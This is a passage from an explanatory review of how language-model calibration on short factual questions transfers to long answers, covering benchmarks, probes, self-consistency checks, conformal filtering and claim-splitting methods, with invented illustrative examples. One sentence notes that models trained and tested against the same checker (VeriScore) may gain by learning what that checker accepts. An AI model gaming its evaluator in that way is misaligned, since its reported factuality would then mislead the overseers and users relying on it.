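In the long answers, models correctly gave 51.3% of the facts requested first but only 30.1% of those requested fifth, a drop of about five points per position. If a model's confidence matched its accuracy on the first fact and stayed there, it would be 21 points too high on the fifth and about 11 points too high on average. A constant confidence of about 41% would have almost no calibration error over all the facts together, but it would be about 11 points too low on the first fact and 11 too high on the fifth.

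But position may not have caused the fall. The long request lists the facts in the order o3-mini wrote the questions, and the study doesn't mention shuffling them. A model writing questions from an article may well start with the main facts and move on to details, which would make the later questions harder.

The study's figures suggest that something like this happened. Most models got between 30% and 50% of the short questions right, and usually did worse in long answers. Yet they got 51.3% of the first facts in long answers right. The first facts were probably easier than average, unless a question becomes easier when four others follow it. The study doesn't break down accuracy on the short questions by position, which would show whether they were easier. If the later questions are harder even when asked alone, a model could recognize this and lower its confidence, and the 21-point gap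 would shrink or disappear.

Some of the fall may also come from omissions, because the grader counted a missing fact as wrong. A model that leaves out a fact has given an incomplete answer, but it hasn't stated anything false with high confidence.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* tested several explanations for a similar decline in the accuracy of biographies by GPT-4o. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% to 90.5% when the requested length rose from 100 words to 500. The amount of preceding text didn't seem to matter. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% accurate after a short section on early life and 92.3% after one of about 400 words.

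GPT-4o's accuracy did depend on how much it had to write about one subject. When it wrote 200 words on each of two parts of a person's life, its facts were 2 to 3 points more accurate than when it wrote 400 words on one part. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o runs out of facts it knows well and fills the remaining space with less certain ones. Unlike the models in SLAQ, o3-mini chose which facts to include, so it may also have run out of prominent ones.

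### Do errors cause more errors?

Right and wrong answers in SLAQ also tended to come in runs. Models got the next answer right 57% of the time after four right answers in a row, but only 24% of the time after three wrong ones. Ul Islam and colleagues call this momentum and describe errors as cascading.

Differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Suppose that on half of the topics a model has a 60% chance of getting each fact right, and on the other half a 20% chance, and that no answer affects any other. A run of right answers then makes it likely that the topic is one of the easy ones. This invented model comes close to all four of the study's figures:

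| Preceding facts | Next fact right, SLAQ | Next fact right, invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Last one wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Last four right | 57% | 60% |
| Last one right | 45% | 50% |
| Last three wrong | 24% | 24% |

SLAQ deliberately mixes popular and obscure topics and pools models of very different ability, so large differences of this kind are likely. The runs are therefore little evidence that one error causes another.

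Changing an earlier statement and letting the model continue is a better test. When the researchers altered facts such as a birth date in the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, that sentence's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 83.0%. The second sentence's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy over everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

Errors did spread in the test by Amit and colleagues from the previous section, in which models replaced each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. The accuracy of the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of the accuracy of the last ten letters. Length had a separate effect, but nearly all of it occurred within the first 67 letters. The two experiments may differ because earlier letters serve as examples of how to do the task, so a model can learn the wrong rule from wrong letters, whereas a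 wrong birth date doesn't teach it a wrong rule for working out where someone went to school.

Even if errors don't cause one another, an error is evidence that other facts in the same answer are wrong. In the invented model, a reader who finds that the last three facts are wrong should be only 24% confident in the next one, although the model gets 40% of all facts right. A model could likewise lower its confidence throughout a biography once it detects that it has little information about the person.

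### Doubt about facts a model does not know

The other paired benchmark, *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models express uncertainty when they should. It covers people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. In one example, models are asked to write a paragraph on the film *V for Vendetta*, including its length, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. Each of these points also has its own short question with a reference answer. The researchers told ten models to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of, and GPT-4o marked each point as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

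Yang and colleagues tested whether a model knows a fact by asking the short question five times, with some randomness. They counted the fact as known if at least one answer was right, and as unknown otherwise. The table shows how often a model was right when it stated a fact without doubt, and how often it voiced doubt about unknown facts.

| Model | Undoubted facts right, alone | Undoubted facts right, long answer | Doubt about unknown facts, alone | Doubt about unknown facts, long answer |
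|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 75.3% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 76.9% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 78.6% | 73.7% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.2% | 70.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.9% | 66.3% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 68.9% | 63.2% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.3% | 58.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 52.7% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
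| Qwen2-7B | 47.8% | 48.7% | 4.1% | 4.0% |

Despite explicit instructions to express uncertainty, no model did so for more than 6% of the facts outside its knowledge, in either short or long answers. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Nine of the ten models were also less accurate in long answers, by 3 to 11 percentage points. A reader who fully trusted every statement the model made without expressing doubt would therefore be more overconfident after reading a long answer than after asking the same questions one at a time. With GPT-4, 23% of such statements would be wrong in the long answers and 16% in the short ones.

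The benchmark counts a fact as known if the model gets it right at least once in five tries, which is a generous definition. A model that is right 30% of the time has an 83% chance of meeting it. Doubt would be reasonable for such a fact, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake. This weakens the benchmark's measures of misplaced doubt more than it weakens the finding in the table, which concerns facts that a model got wrong all five times.

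The study also measured the share of doubts that concerned unknown facts. In long answers, it was 37 to 58% for the six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and 8 to 32% for the other four, though the paper's text is inconsistent about which group did better. The first group seems better at doubting the right facts, but it also has more unknown facts to doubt. The study's other figures imply that about 38% of the facts were unknown to Llama-3-8B and 15% to GPT-4. If these two models had expressed doubt at random, the same percentages of their doubts would have concerned unknown facts. The actual shares in long answers were 41% and 14%, so their doubts gave almost no information about which facts were unknown. Llama-3-70B did better, with 40% of its doubts on unknown facts against about 23% expected by chance.

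### Do models keep their ranking?

Wei and colleagues, who made SimpleQA, left open whether accuracy on short questions correlates with accuracy in long answers. It does across the ten models in UNCLE. Ranking the models by their accuracy on facts they stated without expressing doubt gives nearly the same order for short questions and long answers, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

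This is a favorable test because both forms ask for the same facts and the models range from weak to strong. The top four models span ten points on short questions but only about three in long answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 swap places at the top. A short factual test is therefore less useful for choosing between two leading models of similar strength than the overall correlation suggests.

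The ranking by how often models express doubt about unknown facts is much less stable, with a correlation of 0.52. GPT-4 comes first in long answers and fifth on short questions, while GPT-3.5 comes fifth in long answers and last on short questions. All the rates are so low that small differences can change the order. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that the model that most often expresses doubt about unknown facts on a short test will also do so most often in a biography.

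### Training on short questions and on long answers

Yang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to express doubt, using short examples, long examples or a mixture (70% long), and tested each version on both short questions and long answers. They conclude that training on long examples helps with short questions, but training on short examples doesn't help with long answers. The table gives the results for Llama. The figures for doubt about known facts are calculated from others in the study. The overall score is the share of all facts that the model either knew and stated correctly or didn't know and doubted.

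| Training | Test | Doubt about unknown facts | Doubt about known facts | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Long answers | 1.1% | 1% | 50.7% |
| Short | Long answers | 13.4% | 9% | 50.5% |
| Long | Long answers | 40.7% | 17% | 51.1% |
| Mixed | Long answers | 34.2% | 17% | 53.6% |
| None | Short questions | 2.4% | 2% | 55.8% |
| Short | Short questions | 38.6% | 14% | 63.7% |
| Long | Short questions | 71.3% | 37% | 65.0% |
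| Mixed | Short questions | 38.1% | 15% | 63.5% |

With long training, Llama was about three times as likely to doubt unknown facts in long answers as it was with short training. But the overall scores are almost equal, and both are close to the score before this training. The gain in well-placed doubt came with a loss on known facts. In long answers, Llama stated 81.6% of them correctly before this training and only 57.6% after long training.

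The gap between how often a model doubts unknown facts and how often it doubts known ones supports the study's conclusion better than the overall scores do. In long answers, the model with long training doubted unknown facts 23 points more often than known facts, but the model with short training only about 4 points more often. On short questions, the gaps were about 35 points with long training and 24 with short training. Long training therefore did more to help the model tell unknown facts from known ones in both forms, while most of the extra doubt that short training brought to long answers fell on known and unknown facts alike.

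Mistral fits the conclusion less well. Its overall score on short questions was higher after short training (64.1%) than after long training (60.8%). In long answers, it expressed doubt about 10.8% of unknown facts after short training and 37.8% after long training. Its overall scores on long answers were 47.0% and 52.0%, respectively, but the 47.0% may be a misprint, because the other figures for that version imply about 51%. When the researchers raised the proportion of long examples in Mistral's training from 10% to 90%, its score on short questions fell by nearly eight points.

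Differences other than length could explain part of the advantage of long training. The short examples came from TriviaQA and taught the model to decline unless all ten of its sampled answers were right. The long examples came from biographies and other descriptive texts, which resemble UNCLE's paragraphs, and taught the model to express doubt about claims that a fact-check had found wrong. Each long example also contained many claims, so the model got more practice from the same number of examples.

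Prompting can also affect short and long answers differently. Given ten examples of answers that expressed doubt, Llama doubted 86% of unknown facts on short questions, but stated only 23% of known ones correctly. In long answers, with the same method, it doubted only 12.5% of unknown facts and stated 76% of known ones correctly. A developer who tuned the prompt on short questions would have found the model far too cautious and might have made it less cautious, even though it already doubted too little in long answers.

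### Detectors trained on long text

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues ran a related test in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They used probes, which are predictors trained on a model's hidden states, to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details as the model writes them. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each detail in thousands of long answers. The probe scores every token, and each detail's score is the highest among its tokens.

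Probes for Llama-3.1-8B trained only on long answers did almost as well on TriviaQA as probes trained on TriviaQA itself, with an AUROC less than 0.05 lower. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, however many short examples they were trained on. This is the same asymmetry as in UNCLE, although the method is quite different. Here too, the long training data covered many more subjects and kinds of detail than trivia answers do, so length may not be the reason for the asymmetry.

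The researchers trained their main probes on a mixture of long and short answers. The table compares AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B for a simple version of these probes and three measures that need no training. Perplexity reflects how low a probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, entropy reflects how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens, and semantic entropy reflects how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

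| Measure | TriviaQA | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.902 | 0.760 | 0.651 | 0.714 |
| Entropy | 0.938 | 0.742 | 0.665 | 0.782 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.910 | 0.719 | 0.654 | 0.852 |
| Trained probe | 0.918 | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.845 |

The probe was never trained on mathematics, yet it separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.845. Obeso and colleagues see this as a sign that it detects something more general than invented names. For this model, however, semantic entropy did equally well without any training. The evidence is stronger for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, where the probe scored 0.864 and semantic entropy 0.793. For both models, the probe was trained on a mixture of long and short factual text, so the results show transfer to mathematics from that mixture, not from long text alone.

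The probes also worked on text by other models. Versions that also adjusted the model's weights usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower when they judged another model's answers. They must therefore rely largely on signs of error that models share rather than on what one model remembers. Such a probe could help readers decide what to check, but these results measure discrimination, not calibration.

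### Numerical confidence in both forms

The untrained measures in the table allow a rough comparison of numerical confidence in short and long answers. All three separated right from wrong very well on TriviaQA, but much less well in long answers. For example, perplexity's score fell from 0.902 to 0.760. However, the facts were different, and the labels for long answers were less reliable. In a sample of 50 details, a human agreed with Claude's label only 84% of the time, and labeling errors usually make any measure of confidence look worse.

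In a small test from September 2026, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* asked DeepSeek Flash to state its confidence as a percentage for each answer to 99 trivia questions and for each of 100 claims in biographies of 20 people. On the trivia questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 and a calibration error of 0.029. On the 88 biographical claims that the evidence could settle, the AUROC was 0.884. Average confidence was 92% for true claims and 83% for false ones, or about 91% overall, and 94% of the claims were true. DeepSeek was therefore not overconfident on average in the biographies, but it still gave fairly high confidence to the false claims.

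Only five of the 88 claims were false, so each false claim determines a fifth of the AUROC. The apparent drop from 0.956 could easily be due to chance. An automatic check had marked 20 claims as false, but the researchers found 15 of those verdicts were wrong. Without their corrections, DeepSeek would have looked clearly overconfident in biographies.

The two parts of the test also used different facts, as did the short questions and biographies in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025). UNCLE's paired questions would allow a stricter test, and Yang and colleagues suggest using them with other ways of estimating uncertainty. Researchers could ask for a percentage confidence with each short answer and each matching statement in the paragraph, then check both against the same reference answer. The paragraph would need to stay natural, because DeepSeek wrote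 each biography as five claims, each with its own confidence, which is closer to answering five short questions than to writing an ordinary biography.

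## Splitting a long answer into short questions

Short questions are easier to check than long answers, so researchers have proposed turning a finished text back into short questions. In its full form, the proposal has six steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense without the rest of the text.
3. Write a question whose answer is the claim.
4. Put the question to the model several times, each time in a new conversation that doesn't include the text.
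5. Take the share of fresh answers that agree with the claim as the confidence in it.
6. Keep, hedge or delete the claim, depending on that confidence.

Suppose a biography of Marta Keller, an invented engineer, includes the sentence "Born in 1932, she designed the Norvik harbor bridge, which opened in 1958 and won her the Steel Prize." With ten fresh answers to each question, the check might go like this:

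| Claim | Question | Fresh answers | Confidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Keller was born in 1932 | In what year was the engineer Marta Keller born? | 1932 five times, 1934 four times, 1929 once | 50% | Hedge |
| Keller designed the Norvik harbor bridge | Who designed the Norvik harbor bridge? | Keller nine times, someone else once | 90% | Keep |
| The Norvik harbor bridge opened in 1958 | In what year did the Norvik harbor bridge open? | 1958 ten times | 100% | Keep |
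| Keller won the Steel Prize for the bridge | Which prize did Keller win for the Norvik harbor bridge? | Steel Prize twice, other prizes eight times | 20% | Delete |

The model would then rewrite the sentence as "Marta Keller, who may have been born in 1932, designed the Norvik harbor bridge, which opened in 1958." Most published methods use only some of these steps.

### Comparing samples or asking new questions

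*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) describes an early method that compared texts without asking the model any new questions. GPT-3 wrote 238 encyclopedia-style passages, then 20 more from each prompt. The passages should agree where GPT-3 has reliable information about a subject, while invented details should vary. Annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences in the original passages at least partly false, which shows how much weaker GPT-3 was than current models.

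One variant of the method generated multiple-choice questions about each sentence and had a separate system answer them from the other passages. The table compares it with three alternatives. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect and the chance level depends on how common the target sentences are.

| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding wholly false sentences in partly true passages | Finding true sentences |
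|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 84.3 | 40.1 | 48.1 |
| Small model tests whether passages contradict the sentence | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| ChatGPT judges whether passages support the sentence | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |

Asking questions did much worse than direct comparison, but a small reading-comprehension model answered them rather than GPT-3 itself. Manakul and colleagues also note that one sentence can mix true and false information. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) scores separate facts instead of whole sentences, and its best result for finding false sentences in the same passages was similar, at 92.5.

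Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, did question the model itself. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people, and the researchers labeled 45 of the 150 claims as false. For each claim, GPT-4 generated six questions and gave three brief answers to each. The researchers grouped each question's answers by meaning, together with the original claim, and calculated the entropy

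−Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of the answers in each group. Entropy is zero if all four agree and 1.39 if all four differ. The claim's score is the average over its six questions.

Semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True) that showed the model its fresh answers. The method takes a lot of computation, about 130 fresh answers for a paragraph of some 440 characters. It ranks claims but doesn't give them probabilities, so the test measured discrimination and not calibration.

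Entropy can also hide a direct contradiction. Counting the claim with three fresh answers, the entropy is 0.56 if two of the fresh answers agree with the claim and one doesn't. It is the same if all three agree on 1934 and the claim is 1932. The share of fresh answers that match the claim, as in the Keller example, is 67% in the first case and zero in the second.

More recent comparisons suggest that splitting a text into claims helps, but turning those claims into questions may add little. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of methods on several models and datasets, including 400 new questions on science and geography. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. Measuring how strongly other sampled responses supported a claim worked as well as or better than more complex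 methods, including those that asked questions.

Their question-based score compares the fresh answers with one another, not with the claim, so it has a more serious version of the problem with entropy. If every fresh answer gives 1934, the claim that Keller was born in 1932 still gets a perfect score. The result is therefore weaker evidence against methods that compare fresh answers with the claim.

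*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) compares a model's long answer with its answers to short questions. The method asks the model up to three questions about each claim without showing it the long answer. The model then estimates what percentage of its short answers contradict the claim or anything before it. On biographies, this estimated contradiction rate averaged 7% for GPT-4o and 32% for a Mistral model. On the broader LongFact questions, the rates were 3% and 9%.

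Fan and colleagues report that combining these contradictions with support from other long samples worked better than earlier methods. However, their formula needs checking because, as printed, it defines uncertainty as a claim's support multiplied by a measure of contradiction, which gives a claim that no other sample supports an uncertainty of zero. In the same study, a simpler method that measured token entropy in the short answers did worse than comparing long samples. Its average score on biographies was 0.705, against 0.833 for the share of long samples that supported the claim.

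### Revising the text

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, chain-of-verification, in which a model corrects its own draft. In the version that worked best for biographies in the paper's tests, the model writes a draft, plans questions about it and answers each one without seeing the draft. It then compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version. Each question gets one answer, so the method doesn't produce a confidence value.

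With Llama 65B, the share of supported facts in biographies rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. That works out to a drop from about 9.3 to 8.8 supported facts per biography, and from about 7.3 to 3.5 unsupported ones. The method therefore removed about half of the errors and little correct information.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that when the model listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right. When asked about each person separately, it answered about 70% of the questions correctly. These figures measure different abilities, because listing requires finding people from a birthplace, while each separate question supplies the name. Still, they show that the model often had the information to reject a name it had listed.

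Conformal filtering deletes claims whose confidence falls below a threshold, chosen so that a given proportion of texts should contain no errors. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) set this threshold using texts whose claims people have already checked. For each of these texts, they find the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims.

Suppose nine checked biographies each have such a threshold and the target is 80%. The method uses the eighth-lowest. If a tenth biography comes from the same source, its own threshold is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of needing a threshold no higher than the one chosen. In general, for *n* checked texts and a permitted error rate *α*, the method uses the threshold ranked

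⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

This guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence scores. It would hold even if the scores were random, because poor scores only make the filter delete more claims. Scores that better separate true claims from false ones let it keep more of the true claims. The method can therefore control errors in long text even if calibration doesn't carry over from short questions.

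Mohri and Hashimoto tested it on GPT-4, scoring each claim by how many of five other responses contained it. They checked 50 responses from each of three datasets by hand. On biographies, filtering raised the share of texts with no unsupported claims from about 25% to 80% and kept about half of the claims. It cut one paragraph about the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore to his birth and death years, his origins in Bessarabia and his political activism.

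The guarantee is an average over texts, so 80% could mean 95% for famous people and 65% for obscure ones. The achieved rate also varies with the checked examples, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random splits of the small datasets. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the threshold depend on the prompt, but it guarantees only that a set of candidate answers contains at least one correct answer, so a reader still doesn't know which one to trust.

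Hedging a claim instead of deleting it would preserve the information. Band and colleagues trained a model to hedge its claims, but without asking fresh questions about each one.

### Training a model to leave out doubtful claims

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Calibration-Aware Generation, in which the model itself decides what to keep. While reasoning, the model labels each step as reliable or unreliable. It then writes an answer based on the reliable steps, without asking separate questions.

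To create training examples, the researchers used VeriScore to measure the share of claims in each reasoning step that had support on the web. They labeled steps above a threshold "reliable". GPT-5 then removed or weakened the parts of the original answer that depended on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, these edits raised average factuality from 67.8% to 79.8%. The researchers trained models on both the labels and the revised answers, and trained the smaller models further with guidance from larger ones.

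The table gives averages over five benchmarks. The VeriScore figures combine the share of supported claims with their number, up to a target number.

| Model | Original | Trained to refuse when likely to be wrong | Better of two reward methods | Calibration-Aware Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.9 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
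| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The largest gain was on biographies, where Llama's score rose from 48.2 to 61.1. Training on cleaned-up answers without the reliability labels raised it to 55.7, so the labels seem to account for part of the gain. Randomly changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter, so the labels were affecting what the model included.

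These results don't show that the labels are calibrated, because Luo and colleagues assess calibration by AUC, which measures discrimination. Training and the main test both used VeriScore, so models could have gained partly by learning what that checker accepts. The Qwen models' answers became 56 to 63% shorter, and the score doesn't penalize the loss of true claims beyond the target number. Luo and colleagues compared their method with refusal and reward training, but not with chain-of-verification or conformal filtering, so it is unclear which of the three works best.

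### Can claims be separated without loss?

Splitting a long answer into short questions relies on several assumptions to carry calibration over to the long text. One is that a text is true exactly when each of its claims is true. Mohri and Hashimoto assume this when they merge the remaining claims into a new text, and their guarantee for that text requires that merging adds and removes nothing.

Splitting a long answer into claims is reasonable for many statements in biographies. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with GPT-4's division into claims throughout their dataset. However, a claim may contain more than one fact, such as a date and a place of birth. Separate questions about the date and the place can show which one is doubtful, which a single confidence value for the whole claim can't do.

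Relations between facts are harder to preserve. "Keller resigned because the bridge cracked" could be split into "Keller resigned" and "The bridge cracked", which might both be true even if Keller resigned for another reason. A third claim could state the causal link, but questions like "Why did Keller resign?" often have no short, indisputable answer.

Deleting claims can also change what the remaining ones mean. If a filter removes the sentence introducing a second engineer, "she" in the next sentence may seem to refer to Keller. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore keeps only sets of claims that are coherent as well as factual. This matters most when one claim depends on another, as in a chain of reasoning.

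An example from Mohri and Hashimoto shows that a filtered answer can mislead even when each claim is self-contained. GPT-4's original response listed four people called John Estes and explained that it was unclear which one the question referred to. After filtering, only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes remained. Even if every remaining statement were true, a reader who had asked about the football player would get a biography of the wrong man.

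### Does the isolated question test the claim in its text?

The proposal also assumes that the model's confidence in its answer to an isolated question equals the chance that the claim in the text is right. The previous section gave a reason to doubt this, since models often get a fact right when asked in isolation but wrong in a longer text, or the reverse. But comparing fresh answers with the text can flag such differences. If the text gives Keller's birth year as 1932 and every fresh answer gives the correct year, 1934, the 1932 claim gets zero confidence.

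The paired results imply that the check's usefulness depends on how often the model repeats the same mistake. The table shows what we could learn about a claim in the text from one fresh answer by the more accurate model in the earlier SLAQ-based example.

| When both answers are wrong, chance that they are the same | Chance the claim is true if the fresh answer agrees | Chance the claim is true if it disagrees |
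|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% | 23% |
| 80% | 56% | 31% |

Without the check, 47.5% of the claims are true. Agreement between samples is strong evidence for a claim only if the model's mistakes vary from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for mistakes of this kind, and they acknowledge that it doesn't address consistent errors a model has learned from its training data.

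Fan and colleagues give an example in which asking separate questions revealed a model's uncertainty better than comparing repeated long answers. The model gave a historical figure the wrong profession and invented a career to match. Its other long answers resembled the first, so comparing them suggested high confidence. But when asked separate questions about the profession, the model answered inconsistently.

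Removing the text can also remove information the model needs to interpret the claim. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tested this using P(True). The researchers showed the model each claim alone, with the passage it came from, or with the request that produced it. The table averages their results for the smallest Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 models.

| Dataset | Calibration error, claim alone | Calibration error, with context | AUROC, claim alone | AUROC, with context |
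|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| LongFact | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Entities from chatbot conversations | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Context lowered the calibration error in eight of the nine comparisons behind these averages and never lowered the AUROC, so isolation made this kind of confidence slightly worse. But the study asked for true-or-false judgments, and open questions might benefit more from isolation. Dhuliawala and colleagues had a model answer each question separately and found that open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, partly because the model tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained.

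Their results also show the risk of including the draft. When the model planned and answered its questions with the draft in its prompt, 60.8% of the facts in its revised biographies were supported, compared with 63.7% when it answered each question separately. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless included the preceding text in their prompts. If that text gives the wrong birth year for Keller, new answers about Keller's age at graduation may all agree with the mistake.

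A compromise would be to include only the details needed to identify the subject, such as "Marta Keller, the bridge engineer". But a question can still assume part of the claim. For example, "Which prize did Keller win for the bridge?" encourages the model to name a prize even if Keller never won one. Asking first whether the bridge won any prizes would avoid this, but it would test only part of the original claim.

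### Are these questions like the ones on the benchmarks?

Calibration on short factual questions helps here only if the new questions are similar enough to the test questions. SimpleQA's human authors tried to give every question one indisputable answer. But a model that writes questions about its own claims may produce "What was Keller known for?", which has many reasonable answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues found that answer frequency is lower when a question has several correct answers.

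Farquhar and colleagues say that writing well-targeted questions was the main source of error in their procedure. Some questions missed obvious parts of the claim, so they used six per claim. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) similarly averages uncertainty over five questions per claim. Averaging limits the effect of one bad question, but it can also hide an error that only one question exposes. If five questions are about the bridge and only one is about a doubtful opening date, the average uncertainty may still be low.

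Even a well-written question can be assigned the wrong confidence. The theory of semantic calibration covers only a model's most common answer, but the long answer may contain a less common one, such as 1932 when the model usually answers 1934 if asked the question separately.

The model's choice of facts causes another mismatch. As in the earlier example of state capitals and citations, a model can be calibrated on a mixed test while being underconfident about prominent facts and overconfident about obscure ones. If its biographies contain mostly prominent facts, its confidence in those facts will be too low. Much longer biographies could require more obscure facts and make the model overconfident instead.

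Splitting a long answer into questions that closely match a benchmark's wouldn't help a model that is badly calibrated on that benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, often repeated the same wrong answer on SimpleQA, and it would probably show the same overconfidence if a biography were split into similar questions.

The practical solution is to check some claims from the kind of text the system will produce, then adjust the confidence values. Conformal filtering already does this with long answers. The correction may need repeating for each new kind of text. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) found that scores from one version of SelfCheckGPT had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings of biographies, but only 0.05 on solutions to AIME mathematics problems.

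### Combining ten claims at 90% confidence

Suppose splitting a long answer produces ten claims, each with a calibrated confidence of 90%. The expected number of true claims is the sum of their probabilities, 10 × 0.9 = 9, whether or not the errors are independent.

The chance that all ten claims are true does depend on how their errors are related. If the errors are independent, it is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35. In general, for claims with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>,

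max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)) ≤ chance that all are true ≤ the smallest *p*<sub>i</sub>.

For these ten claims, the limits are 0 and 0.9. The table shows four possibilities, each with nine true claims on average.

| How errors occur | Chance all ten are true | Chance at least nine are true |
|---|---|---|
| Every text has exactly one false claim | 0 | 1 |
| Errors are independent | 0.35 | 0.74 |
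| Half the texts have claims at 98%, half at 82%, with independent errors within each text | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| All ten claims are true or false together | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The third row is probably closest to ordinary biographies, since models know some people better than others. Its 90% is an average over two kinds of text. A confidence method that could distinguish them would give 98% for one and 82% for the other.

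Errors within one text can also be linked. If the model has confused Keller with another engineer, her birth year, university and prize may all be wrong. Asking ten separate questions gives ten confidence values but doesn't reveal this connection. Sampling several complete biographies could reveal it by showing which claims appear together. However, those samples might all contain the same confusion.

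A developer can use the sum of calibrated claim confidences to estimate what share of claims are true across many texts, but needs the joint probability that all the claims in a text are true to estimate how many texts are free of errors. If errors are independent, a ten-claim text needs about 97.8% confidence in each claim to have an 80% chance of being free of errors. A five-claim text needs about 95.6%, which is one reason deleting claims makes a strict target easier to reach.

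Conformal filtering does not assume that errors are independent. It sets its threshold by measuring how often whole texts still contain an error after filtering, so the threshold reflects any correlation between errors in the checked examples. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a version that guarantees a chosen fraction of true claims in each text. This version also sets its threshold from whole texts, because claims can be calibrated on average even when a few texts are almost entirely wrong.

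### What the text leaves out

Splitting tests only the claims that appear in the answer. If the biography omits the 1971 collapse of the Norvik harbor bridge, none of the questions will cover it. Every statement in the biography could be true and well calibrated, and the reader would still be badly misled about Keller's career.

Filtering can make omissions worse. A claim about the collapse might be true but appear in few samples, so a filter based on frequency would delete it and keep a bland statement about Keller's contribution to engineering. A score that measures only the share of supported claims would then improve. VeriScore's target number of claims discourages very short answers, but ten minor facts count as much as ten important ones.

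Claims that are each true can also suggest something false when combined. "The bridge closed in 1971" and "Keller left the company in 1971" may lead readers to think that Keller left because of the closure. If the two events were unrelated, separate questions about the dates would reveal no error. A checker would need to ask what a reader is likely to infer from the passage, which is closer to Band and colleagues' reader-based definition of calibration.

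To find omissions, a checker could start from the request instead of the answer. The SLAQ and UNCLE benchmarks do this by listing the facts that a response should contain. Someone could prepare similar questions about any engineer's major projects, failures and awards, and look for the answers in the biography. This would reveal that the biography left out a collapse, but only if the person or model preparing the questions included one about failures.

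## Splitting a chain of reasoning into checkable steps

A worked solution to a mathematics problem also consists of short statements, so it might seem possible to check it in the same way as a biography. Consider a multiplication done in three steps:

1. 47 × 80 = 3,760
2. 47 × 6 = 282
3. 3,760 + 282 = 4,042, so 47 × 86 = 4,042

If the model mistakenly writes 47 × 6 = 272, it will probably then write 3,760 + 272 = 4,032, which is correct addition but gives the wrong final answer. If it instead writes 3,760 + 272 = 4,042, the final answer is right but doesn't follow from the previous steps. A checker therefore has to verify both that each step is true and that it follows from the steps before it.

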